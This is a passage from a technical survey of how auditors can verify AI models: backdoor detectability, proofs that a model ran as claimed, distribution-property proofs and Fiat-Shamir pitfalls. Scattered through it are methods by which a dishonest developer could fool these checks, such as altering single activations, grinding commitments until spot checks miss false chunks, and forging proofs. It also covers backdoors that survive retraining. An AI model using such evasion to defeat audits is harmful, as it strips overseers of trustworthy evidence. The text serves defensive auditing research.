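The argument is consistent with the theorems on undetectable backdoors because it assumes that attackers don't tamper with the weights or the randomness of training, but a dishonest developer can do both. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, and an auditor examining a model before its release may have none. Kaneko's result addresses only how hard it is to work out the trigger rule from such examples, not how to get them or detect that a backdoor exists.

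### Open questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists unsolved problems about backdoors in *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of its Alignment Project's research agenda. It asks for better formal definitions of when a class of models is defendable, and for the conditions under which defence is possible. It also asks whether further training can remove backdoors, and what other methods might work. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training, but left open how far this holds for the backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights.

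Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender can efficiently protect any class of models that is efficiently learnable. They also proved that some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Another problem on UK AISI's list is to find a natural example of such a class.

The agenda also includes finding a more general way to insert undetectable backdoors than the 2022 method, which needs a network with a special periodic structure. Bogdanov and colleagues' result doesn't need that structure and works for networks with many layers, but it does need the frozen random first layer.

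## Checking that the model was run as claimed

An auditor with access to a model's weights can establish with near certainty that a particular answer came from them, even though it may miss a backdoor when reading them. The last step of commit-sample-prove needs this kind of check, as does any auditor that suspects the developer of answering test prompts with a more cautious model. The auditor could repeat the whole computation, but that takes expensive hardware. Other methods take far less work, and the basic ones are reliable even if the developer has unlimited computing power.

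### Testing a matrix product

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices A and B in the standard way takes 4096³, or 6.9 × 10¹⁰, multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper way to test whether a claimed product C is right:

1. After receiving C, the auditor picks a vector r of 4096 random numbers.
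2. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and separately computes Cr.
3. It accepts if A(Br) = Cr.

The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3 × 4096², or about 5 × 10⁷, multiplications. That is about 1,400 times fewer than multiplying the two full matrices directly.

The numbers come from a finite field of size p. When p is prime, the field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. For example, if p is 101, then 60 + 60 = 19. The proof of the error bound uses the fact that every number in the field except zero has a reciprocal.

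Let D = AB − C. If the claimed product is wrong, D has some entry D_jk that is not zero. The test accepts only if Dr = 0, so in particular row j must give

D_j1·r₁ + … + D_jk·r_k + … = 0.

Once every entry of r except r_k is fixed, exactly one value of r_k solves the equation, because D_jk has a reciprocal. The auditor picks that value with probability 1/p, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. For p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a common choice, this is less than one in 10¹⁸. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows that if the entries of r are only zeros and ones, the same argument gives a probability of at most 1/2.

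The bound holds without any hardness assumption, but the developer must send C before it learns r. Otherwise it could add to C any matrix that gives zero when multiplied by r, and the result would still pass the test.

### Checking one token at a time

A chatbot writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each new token, it multiplies its weight matrices by single vectors. Freivalds' test saves the auditor no work on these products, because testing whether Mx = y would require multiplying a random vector by M, which takes as much work as computing Mx.

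An auditor that checks a finished answer can avoid the problem by combining the vectors for all the tokens into one matrix and testing a single matrix product. Users who want to check each token as it arrives can't do this, but *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) gives them a different test, which also holds against a server with unlimited computing power.

The user could recompute a few randomly chosen entries of y. But if only one of 4,096 entries is wrong, checking 200 of them finds it less than 5% of the time. Merbaum and colleagues therefore apply an error-correcting code, which turns a vector into a longer one in such a way that any change to the original alters at least a fixed fraction δ of the longer vector. Anyone can apply the code to the public matrix M once, in advance, and check that the result is correct. For each product, the user then compares a random combination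 of t entries of the encoded vectors. A wrong y passes with probability at most

(1 − δ)^t + 1/(p − 1).

The first term is the chance that none of the t entries is an altered one, and the second is the chance that the errors cancel out. If δ is 10%, t is 200 and p is about 2³¹, the total is just over one in a billion. A second independent check squares this probability.

In this system, the server sends the results of the matrix products, and the user's own computer does the remaining steps, which take much less computation. Merbaum and colleagues tested it with a laptop and a desktop computer on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Each machine generated text 81 to 270 times faster than it could by running the model itself. The machines also produced 7 to 33 tokens per second from the 400-billion-weight Llama 4, which neither could run on its own. The server does almost no extra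 work. However, the weights must be public, and the user has to store a large amount of precomputed data, which the researchers call a key bottleneck.

### Sumcheck, round by round

With Freivalds' test, the developer must send the auditor the result of every matrix product in the model. The sumcheck protocol lets the auditor check many layers without receiving the values in between. The protocol itself checks a claimed sum of a polynomial over all combinations of zeros and ones for its variables.

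Take the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₃ + 1

in a field of size 101. The developer claims that its values at the eight points from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) add up to 20, which is true. In round 1, it sends a polynomial h₁ in a single variable, which it obtains by leaving x₁ open and summing over x₂ and x₃. The auditor checks that h₁(0) + h₁(1) equals the claimed sum. It then picks a random number for x₁ and evaluates h₁ there, which gives a new claim about a sum with one variable fewer.

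| Round | Developer sends | Auditor checks | Random number | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁(x) = 8x + 6 | 6 + 14 = 20 | 5 | 46 |
| 2 | h₂(x) = 12x + 17 | 17 + 29 = 46 | 3 | 53 |
| 3 | h₃(x) = 21x + 16 | 16 + 37 = 53 | 4 | 100 |

After round 3, the auditor computes g(5, 3, 4) itself. It gets 15 + 24 + 60 + 1 = 100, as claimed, and accepts.

Now suppose the developer claims that the sum is 21. The true h₁ would fail the first check, so the developer has to send another polynomial, such as 9x + 6, which passes because 6 + 15 = 21. At the random number 5, this polynomial gives 51, whereas the true value is 46, and the developer now has to defend 51. It can send 17x + 17 in round 2 and 36x + 16 in round 3 and pass both checks, but it ends up claiming that g(5, 3, 4) is 160, or 59 in this field. The auditor computes 100 and rejects.

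The developer escapes only if a false polynomial happens to agree with the true one at the auditor's random number. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so this happens with probability at most d/p in each round. For n variables, the total error is at most

nd/p.

In the example it is 3/101, or about 3%. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, it would be about one in 10¹⁸. As with Freivalds' test, the guarantee holds even if the developer has unlimited computing power, but the developer must send each polynomial before seeing the random number for that round.

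Checking eight terms this way saves no work, but a sum with 30 variables has more than a billion terms. The auditor checks that sum in 30 short rounds and then evaluates g at one point.

### From the output back to the input

To use sumcheck on a neural network, the parties turn each table of numbers into a polynomial. A table with two entries, 7 and 10, becomes 7 + 3x, which equals 7 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1. The polynomial also has values elsewhere, such as 22 at x = 5. A 4096 × 4096 matrix becomes a polynomial in 24 variables, one for each of the 12 bits of the row number and the 12 bits of the column number, with degree one in each variable. Computer scientists call this polynomial the multilinear extension of the matrix and mark it with a tilde.

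Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its input Y by the weights W to get Z. The extensions then satisfy

Z̃(q, r) = Σ_j W̃(q, j)·Ỹ(j, r),

where j runs over all 12-digit strings of zeros and ones. The auditor picks a random point (q, r) and computes Z̃(q, r) from the output that the developer reported. If the output is wrong anywhere, this value is almost certainly wrong too. Twelve rounds of sumcheck then reduce the claim to the values of W̃(q, s) and Ỹ(s, r) at a random point s.

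W̃(q, s) depends only on the weights, but Ỹ(s, r) depends on the previous layer's output, so the parties run sumcheck on that layer next and continue back until they reach the prompt, which the auditor knows. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced this layer-by-layer method in 2008 for any computation made of layers of additions and multiplications. Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) added a special protocol for matrix products.

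In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) combined these methods to check neural networks that ran on an untrusted server, which they believed nobody had done before. Their networks had three or four layers and recognised handwritten digits or speech sounds. The networks squared each number between the matrix products, because squaring is a polynomial and the more usual functions are not. The client itself computed the last step, which isn't a polynomial.

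The soundness error was at most 3b·Σnᵢ/p, where b is the number of inputs in a batch and nᵢ is the width of layer i. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, this was less than one in a billion. On the speech network, the client could check the results 8 to 82 times faster than it could run the network, with the largest speedups on the largest batches. The proofs added about 5% to the server's work and were under 8 kilobytes.

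### Where the unconditional guarantee stops

The auditor needs W̃(q, s), the value of the weights' polynomial at a random point, for every weight matrix. In SafetyNets, the client has the weights and computes this value itself. That takes work proportional to the number of weights, about as much as running the model on a single token, so the client saves work by checking thousands of tokens or a large batch of inputs at once. The guarantee is unconditional, but a developer that guards its weights won't agree to give them to the auditor.

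An auditor that sees the weights only once, perhaps at a secure site, could prepare for later checks. It would choose a future check's random numbers in advance, evaluate the weights' polynomials at the resulting points, and take away only the points and the values, one for each matrix. The check would still be unconditional if the developer did not learn the points beforehand. Each set of points works only once, because the auditor reveals it during sumcheck. A trusted body that holds the weights could also supply the values.

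Without the weights or a trusted value, the auditor has to rely on a commitment. A polynomial commitment lets the developer commit to the weights in a short message and later prove the value of W̃ at any point. But a short message can't bind a developer with unlimited computing power. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit commitments, far fewer than the possible models, so many models must share a commitment. A developer that could search through them might open the commitment to the value it needs. To bind such a developer, the commitment would have to be about as long as the weights.

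The soundness error then has two parts. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), a method for checking outsourced neural networks, bounds the probability of accepting a wrong matrix product by v/p + negl(λ). The v/p term comes from sumcheck and holds however much computing power the developer has. The negl(λ) term, where λ is the security parameter, is negligible only if the developer can't break the cryptography. The complete protocol is therefore an argument, although sumcheck on its own is a proof. Freivalds' test also has to rely on cryptography here, because an auditor that holds only a commitment to the secret weights cannot multiply them by a random vector.

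### Rounding, nonlinear steps and unpredictable hardware

Arithmetic in finite fields is exact, but AI models normally run on floating-point numbers. Computers round these after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + 1 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction.

Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the result of running a model can depend on the software routine, how many requests the server processes together, and the order in which it adds numbers. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and then every later token may change. So an honest developer could fail a check that requires an exact match. If the auditor tolerates small differences instead, a dishonest developer has some room to cheat.

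Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rules for rounding, so the weights, the prompt and a random seed determine the answer exactly. For nonlinear steps, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. The system must also rule out wraparound, because a developer could otherwise exploit the fact that, for example, 120 and 19 are the same number in a field of size 101. Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion table lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens.

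The proof then applies to the whole-number version, which behaves somewhat differently from the original. In Solberg's test on ordinary text, the two versions chose the same next token 86.3% of the time. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured about 85% for a smaller model. An earlier version of theirs had used too few bits in one part of the network and produced nonsense. Differences in tokens matter less if the answers are equally good. On two other models, Solberg found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The harm rate might change by a different amount, so a developer that passes the audit with the whole-number version should also serve that version to users.

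The conditions that a proof system checks may also not fully match the intended computation, in which case even a sound proof would not show the auditor that the model was run as claimed. In Lim and Yong's system, one step accepts any result within a small range, and they have not proved that every result in that range leads to the same answer.

### Opening random paths through the computation

Proving every step is slow. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose checking a small random part of the computation instead. The developer commits to the execution trace, which lists the activation of every neuron, meaning the number that the neuron passes on. The auditor:

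1. picks a random neuron in the output layer;
2. asks the developer to open its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights that connect them;
3. checks that these numbers fit together;
4. picks one of the neurons that feed into it at random and repeats the check there, until it reaches the input.

The method assumes that the auditor already has a correct commitment to the weights. Its security also depends on trace separation, the researchers' term for the assumption that if two models give substantially different outputs, their activations also differ enough for a random path to find a discrepancy. This assumption is an empirical claim about neural networks, so the guarantee is neither information-theoretic nor computational in the ordinary sense.

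The experiments support the assumption when a developer runs a different model and commits to that model's genuine trace. Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, and found measurable differences in every block of layers, averaging only 0.013 in the earliest block and 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge traces by numerical optimisation. About 3.5 million random paths through the forgeries all showed clear discrepancies. But these tests cover only a few attacks, and a better one may exist.

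A developer that can write any trace it likes can cheat by running the model honestly up to some layer, changing one activation there, and computing everything afterwards correctly from the changed value. Only the changed activation fails the check. If the layer has N neurons, a random path goes through the changed one with probability 1/N, so Anchuri and colleagues conclude that checking one path cannot guarantee a detection probability above 1/N.

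In a layer with 4,096 neurons, finding the change with 95% probability takes about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 megabytes per path, the openings would total more than 40 gigabytes if they did not overlap, about three times the size of the model. Changing one activation may not be enough to turn a harmful answer into a harmless one, but Anchuri and colleagues say that more sophisticated changes to a language model's output can make detection very unlikely. They leave full soundness for such models as an open problem.

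The method's advantage is speed. Committing to the trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a path took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves the whole computation, took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. Its proof was smaller, at 183 kilobytes. zkLLM also hides the weights, whereas each path reveals some of them.

### Proving random pieces

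Lim and Yong sample larger chunks of the computation, each about half a layer. The developer commits to the numbers that pass between chunks, the auditor picks some chunks at random, and the developer proves that it computed those correctly. The developer must always prove the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer.

If b of M chunks are wrong and the auditor samples s of them, it misses all the wrong ones with probability

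C(M − b, s)/C(M, s),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s chunks from M. For Llama-2-70B, M was 161 and s was 3, so the auditor would find a single wrong chunk with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. Raising this to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same false computation. Nothing in the method spreads a small error across many chunks, as the code in Merbaum and colleagues' test does.

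The developer must commit before it learns which chunks the auditor will pick. Lim and Yong found that if the choice of chunks is computed from the commitment alone, a cheating developer can keep changing its commitment until the sample misses the false chunks. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At the sampling rate used for the 70B model, the first attempt would usually succeed. A random number from the auditor or a public beacon prevents this, provided the developer can register only one commitment per request.

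Sampling is less efficient than it looks if the developer cheats in only one chunk. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving five random chunks and the two fixed ones took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47. The sampled proof takes 22% as long but finds a single wrong chunk only 11% of the time. By these figures, which come from single runs, an auditor that can choose which answers to check would catch about twice as many false answers in the same computing time by having fewer answers proved in full. Sampling is the better choice against a developer that swaps in a different model, because that would make most chunks wrong.

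### What the checks cost in 2026

Full proofs have become much faster since zkLLM. Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. For the three models Solberg tested, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model. Anthropic's FlashProve works on a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion weights and keeps the weights secret. Merbaum and colleagues cite a time of 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt. Solberg reports that FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second when it proves many requests together.

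| | Model | Part proved or opened | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Everything | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | Everything, for 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400B | One next token | 58.8 s | 18.8 MB | about 21 s |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 chunks | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s |
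| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | One random path | 5.8 ms to commit | about 3.4 MB | 12.44 ms |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the hardware and text lengths differ. Lim and Yong's figure also excludes the time spent running the whole-number model, which was more than 97% of the total.

For the 3% claim, the developer can prove just 119 of its 14,023 answers. It commits to its full list of answers and scores, and the auditor then spot-checks 119 entries as before. For each one, the auditor also asks for a proof that the committed model produced the answer, so it detects a changed answer as well as a false score.

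At the speed Solberg measured, the developer could generate 119 proofs of up to 4,096 tokens each in about three hours on one graphics processor, for less than $8. The auditor could check them in about 38 minutes on one processor core, and the proofs would take up about 17 gigabytes. Re-scoring the answers by hand would still take ten hours.

These proofs are not zero knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, and recommends the system for open models. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches.

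## What computational assumptions add and what they risk

A developer that keeps its weights secret can give the auditor only a short commitment to them, so any proof about the model depends on cryptography. Cryptography also makes proofs shorter, allows proofs of more kinds of claim, and lets the developer produce a certificate that people outside the audit can check. The certificate needs the strongest assumption, and researchers have found cases where that assumption fails.

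### How short an unconditional proof can be

If a program scores the answers, the claim that a committed model gives harmful answers to 3% of a list of prompts is an NP statement. The developer could prove it by sending the weights to the auditor, but the weights are secret, and a billion 16-bit weights take up 2 gigabytes.

Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, showed why a much shorter unconditional proof is unlikely to exist for NP statements in general. Suppose the developer and the auditor exchange at most c bits in total. Then a computer can decide whether the statement is true, without any developer, in a number of steps on the order of

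2^O(c) × (a polynomial in the length of the statement).

The computer treats the conversation as a game and draws a tree of every possible exchange of messages. It then gives each point in the tree a value, starting from the ends:

- At the end of a conversation, the value is the probability that the auditor accepts.
- Where the auditor sends the next message, the value is the average over its possible messages, weighted by their probabilities.
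- Where the developer sends the next message, the value is the highest one it can reach, because a cheating developer would choose the best message.

The value at the start is the highest chance any developer has of getting the auditor to accept. It is at least 2/3 for a true statement and at most 1/3 for a false one, so the computer can tell true statements from false ones. The tree has at most about 2^c branching points. The auditor may use many more random bits than it sends, but Goldreich and Håstad prove that a random sample of about c·2^c possible settings of those bits gives a good enough estimate.

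Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any true-or-false values make a logical formula true, is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If an unconditional proof that a formula with n variables has a solution required exchanging only √n bits, a computer could decide satisfiability in about 2^O(√n) steps, whereas the best known methods take a number of steps exponential in n for the hardest formulas.

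This theorem counts the messages in both directions. The developer's own messages can be much shorter if the auditor hides its random choices. For example, to check that two graphs are not isomorphic, the auditor secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the developer which one it was. The developer replies with a single bit. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a developer with enough computing power can always answer correctly, but if they are, it can only guess.

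Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, therefore counted only the bits that the prover sends. They proved that if b bits are enough for an NP-complete problem such as satisfiability, there are also interactive proofs that a formula has no solution, which use a constant number of messages and an amount of computation exponential in b. If b grew only as fast as the logarithm of the formula's length, these new proofs would be efficient, and the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists think doesn't happen. If honest provers also always passed, every unsatisfiable formula would have short evidence that anyone could check, which is an even stronger consequence.

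Both theorems concern general methods and how the resources they need grow. They don't rule out a short unconditional proof for a particular model or a special kind of model.

They also don't contradict the short proofs for neural networks whose weights the auditor has, such as the SafetyNets proofs of under 8 kilobytes. An auditor with the weights and the prompts can settle the claim by running the model. The theorem guarantees only a method that takes at most 2^O(c) steps, and running the model is already much faster. Short unconditional proofs reduce this auditor's work, but they don't replace missing evidence.

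### Kilian's argument

In 1992 Joe Kilian found a short argument for every NP statement. It starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, a long string that encodes the evidence with a lot of redundancy. If the statement is false, every string contains so many inconsistencies that a verifier reading a few random positions will probably find one. This guarantee needs no hardness assumption, as long as the string is fixed before the verifier chooses the positions.

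Sending the whole string would defeat the purpose, since it is longer than the original evidence. Kilian's prover commits to it with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short output, typically 256 bits. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The protocol takes four messages:

1. The auditor chooses a hash function and sends its description.
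2. The developer writes out the PCP, hashes its entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. It sends this hash, the root of what cryptographers call a Merkle tree.
3. The auditor sends random bits, which determine the positions it wants to read.
4. The developer sends the entries at those positions, each with the neighbouring hashes that the auditor needs to recompute the root.

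For a string with 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) entries, each entry comes with 40 hashes of 32 bytes, so an auditor that reads 100 entries receives about 128 kilobytes. Doubling the string's length would add only one hash per entry.

A developer with unlimited computing power could find collisions and then open each position to whatever value the auditor's check requires. The value at the start of this protocol's game tree is therefore close to 1 even for false statements, so it doesn't distinguish them from true ones. The argument of Goldreich and Håstad therefore doesn't apply.

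Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, give the tightest known bound on what an efficient cheater can achieve. For a string of ℓ entries and a cheater that runs for t steps, the soundness error is at most

ε_PCP + ε_binding + ε.

The first term is the unconditional error of the PCP. The second is the probability that an attacker with more time, on the order of (ℓ/ε)·t steps, can open the commitment in two ways. The third, ε, is a tolerance the analyst can choose, but a smaller ε gives the attacker in the second term more time.

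The extra time comes from running the cheater many times in the proof. To show that a successful cheater would break the hash function, Chiesa and colleagues reconstruct the string the cheater committed to. Each run reveals only a few entries, so they rewind the cheater and run it again.

This makes the provable guarantee rather weak for realistic numbers. Suppose the string has 2⁴⁰ entries, a very well-resourced cheater can run 2⁸⁰ steps, and the 256-bit hash function has no weakness beyond the collisions that any such function must have. Ignoring constants, the bound allows the cheater about a 2.5% chance of success on top of the PCP's own error. An analysis that treats the hash function as perfectly random gives a chance of less than one in 10²⁸. Nobody knows whether the gap comes from a real weakness or only from the limits of the analysis. Chiesa and colleagues show that a much better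 bound would also improve the best known analysis of Schnorr's protocol, a standard identification scheme, which cryptographers have tried to do for years.

Writing out a full PCP is too slow for practical use, but later systems keep the same structure. They combine an unconditional proof, such as sumcheck, with a commitment that keeps the developer from changing its secret data.

When the weights are secret, an auditor must also require knowledge soundness. Many models share each short commitment, so for almost any score, some set of weights probably matches the commitment and achieves that score. A proof that such weights exist is therefore useless unless it also shows that the developer has them. Chiesa and colleagues prove a similar bound for this stronger property.

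### Claims about whole distributions

Some claims concern the shape of a whole distribution rather than a single number such as the harm rate. A company that sells training data might claim that its records come from at least 500,000 of a million customers, or that no small group of customers dominates them. For a distribution over N possible values, it takes on the order of N/log N samples to estimate how many of the values occur, the entropy (a measure of how spread out the distribution is), or the distance from a uniform distribution.

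An untrusted prover can greatly reduce this number. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) describes earlier two-message proofs by Herman and Rothblum that verify each of these quantities with on the order of √N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million customers, √N is 1,000 and N/log N is about 72,000 (using natural logarithms), but the actual saving also depends on the omitted constants and logarithmic factors.

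Those proofs are unconditional, but they cover only label-invariant properties, which stay the same when the values are relabeled. For example, they cover the number of customers in a data set, but not whether older customers appear more often than younger ones, because that depends on which customer is which.

*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) extends verification to nearly every property by settling for an argument instead of a proof. The only requirement is that a computer given a complete description of the distribution could estimate the distribution's distance from the property in polynomial time. Like Kilian's, the argument assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist.

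The developer first learns an explicit approximation Q of the distribution and commits to it with a Merkle tree. The auditor checks that Q is close to the true distribution by comparing it with its own samples. The remaining claim concerns only committed data, and the developer can prove it with a PCP. The auditor can also ask for the probability of any value under Q, the total probability of all values up to a given one, or a random draw from Q. The Merkle tree forces the developer to answer every question from the same Q.

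The table compares this argument with the unconditional protocols that Herman and Rothblum discuss. It ignores logarithmic factors and the dependence on precision.

| | Sound against | Properties covered | Auditor's samples | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiesa and Gur (2018) | Any prover | General properties | √N | N |
| Herman and Rothblum (2022, 2023) | Any prover | Label-invariant properties | √N | √N |
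| Herman and Rothblum (2024), bounded depth or memory | Any prover | Properties that a computation with limited depth or memory can check | N^(1−α), where α is below 0.1 | N^(1−α) |
| Herman and Rothblum (2024), argument | Efficient provers | Nearly all properties that a computer can check in polynomial time | √N | √N |

Compared with the protocol of Chiesa and Gur, the hardness assumption reduces communication and the auditor's computing time, since the developer no longer has to send a description of the whole distribution. It does not reduce the number of samples. The auditor needs on the order of √N samples to verify even simple properties, and this lower bound applies to arguments too.

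The argument also applies to the problem behind PAC verification, in which a client wants to know whether a trained model is close to the best in its class. Herman and Rothblum show that a client can check this for a data set of N labelled examples by sampling on the order of √N/ε² of them, where ε is how far the model may fall short of the best. The company must have trained the model with a polynomial-time method that minimises the error on its data. If N is close to the VC dimension, checking takes provably fewer examples than learning.

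A practical drawback is that the auditor has to send the developer its samples, which might be private conversations or medical records. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* addresses this concern by studying what an auditor can verify while protecting its sample with differential privacy. The auditor can also protect its sample by using a public-coin protocol, in which it sends only random bits. Herman gives such a protocol for label-invariant properties, but it needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples, or about 10,000 for a million customers instead of 1,000.

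### When the developer has few samples too

In all these protocols with a √N verifier, the honest developer needs about N samples, enough to learn nearly the whole distribution. For the harm rate, the developer's work is on the order of 1/g², regardless of the number of possible prompts. One might hope the developer's work could be similarly small for other properties, at least those that are fairly easy to test.

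*Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) proves that, for several natural properties, a proof system cannot substantially reduce the number of samples the auditor needs unless the honest developer draws many more than testing requires. One such property is that a distribution is uniform over some unknown subset of the N possible values. An auditor can test this without the developer's help using on the order of N^(2/3) samples. In any proof system for this property, either the auditor still needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples or the honest developer needs on the order of N.

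With a million values, an auditor working alone needs about 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. With the developer's help, the auditor needs only about 1,000, but an honest developer then has to collect about a million, 100 times as many as the auditor would need alone.

The proof shows that a developer with too few samples tells the auditor nothing it could not have made up. Such a developer might as well send its whole sample at the start, since the auditor could then work out the rest of its messages. Now suppose an auditor has no developer at all. It can:

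1. mix the unknown distribution equally with a known uniform one over invented values, then shuffle the names of all the values;
2. write a fake developer's message using only values from the known part, with the pattern of repeats that a real sample would have;
3. run the verifier on this message and on fresh samples of its own.

If the unknown distribution is uniform over half its values, the fake message looks like an honest one, so the verifier accepts. Otherwise the fake message is a cheating strategy, so the verifier rejects. The auditor has therefore tested the property without the developer's help, using only the verifier's samples, so the verifier needs at least as many samples as any such test requires. This argument works only if the developer's sample is small enough for the known part to supply every value in it.

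Herman and Rothblum point out that the result also holds for arguments. So even under a hardness assumption, the honest developer must collect at least on the order of N samples unless the auditor gives up its saving. They prove similar results for the probability that k samples are all the same, the distance from uniform, and the number of values that occur.

The obstacle does not affect every property. In comments on *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, Goldreich notes that he and Rothblum found protocols in which both parties use few samples, but only for some unnatural properties. *Verification of Statistical Properties* changes the definition of the task so that a verifier can use only a constant number of samples. Its main example is verifying the claim that two distributions are far apart.

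### Convincing people outside the audit

Suppose an auditor completes an interactive proof with a developer and publishes the full transcript. The public has little reason to believe it, because the transcript is convincing only to someone who knows that the challenges were random, and the auditor and the developer could have agreed on them beforehand. If the protocol is zero knowledge, a simulator can produce a convincing transcript without the developer's participation.

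In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the auditor's challenges with the output of a hash function. The developer writes its first message, hashes it together with the statement, and uses the result as the first challenge. It generates any later challenges the same way and publishes the whole record. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and check the answers, even years later. The method requires a public-coin protocol, so it doesn't apply directly to Herman and Rothblum's argument, in which the auditor sends samples.

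A cheater can now make attempts in private. If the hash produces a challenge the cheater can't answer, the cheater changes its first message slightly and tries again. With an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, a cheater facing a live auditor succeeds less than once in a trillion attempts, and each failure exposes it. At a billion private attempts a second, the same cheater would expect to succeed in about 18 minutes.

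Designers therefore aim for an error of around 2⁻¹²⁸. A billion machines, each making a billion attempts a second, would then need about 10 trillion years on average to cheat successfully. With an error of one in a billion, which is small enough for an interactive proof, a cheater making a thousand attempts a second would need only about 12 days.

This is a serious problem for spot checks. In the 3% example, 119 checks miss every false score up to 5% of the time. If a hash of the developer's list decided which scores the auditor checks, a dishonest developer would need about 20 attempts to find a list whose false scores all go unchecked. It wouldn't have to run its model again, because hiding a different set of harmful answers changes the hash. Reducing the chance of missing every false score to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 3,505 checks, almost the same as the 3,506 evaluations that an auditor without any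 help needs under Hoeffding's inequality.

A public random beacon avoids this if the developer can publish only one list and a new draw picks the 119 positions after publication. But the developer has to wait for the draw, and anyone who checks the certificate later has to trust the record of when the developer published the list.

*Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* proves that for a broad class of protocols with several rounds, a cheater that computes Q hashes multiplies its chance of success by a factor proportional to Q, as in the calculation above. When several copies of such a protocol run in parallel, the factor can be far larger.

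For example, suppose a protocol has two rounds, and a cheater gets away with a false claim if it is lucky in either one, with a probability of 2⁻¹⁶ in each. Eight parallel copies have an error of about 2⁻¹²⁰ in a live conversation. Working offline, the cheater can keep changing its first message until it is lucky in four of the copies, which takes at most about 2⁶⁴ attempts. It can then keep that message and change the second one until it is lucky in the other four. The total is about 2⁶⁵ attempts, instead of the 2¹²⁰ needed against a live auditor, who would not let the cheater retry the second round while keeping its result from the first.

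The hash must also cover everything the cheater could alter. If a programmer forgets to include the statement, the cheater can fix the challenges first, then look for a false statement that fits them. Researchers have found this mistake in working systems.

### False statements with valid proofs

Even when it allows for enough attempts at cheating, the security proof for the Fiat-Shamir method usually treats the hash function as a perfectly random function that everyone can consult. Real hash functions are short public programs, and this assumption isn't literally true of any program, so no one can reduce it to the difficulty of a problem such as factoring. Cryptographers had long known of protocols for which the method fails with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail.

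*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows a failure in a standard argument used in practice. The argument builds on the layer-by-layer method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which also underlies SafetyNets. For every choice of hash function, the paper constructs a program and a valid proof of a false statement about the program's result. It also shows that any program has a version that gives the same output for every input, but for which any result can be "proved".

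The attack doesn't work against the interactive protocol, because a live auditor chooses challenges at random. It also doesn't produce false proofs for a program that someone else chose without the attack in mind. Some versions use a program that doesn't depend on the hash function, but these are less practical or need further assumptions.

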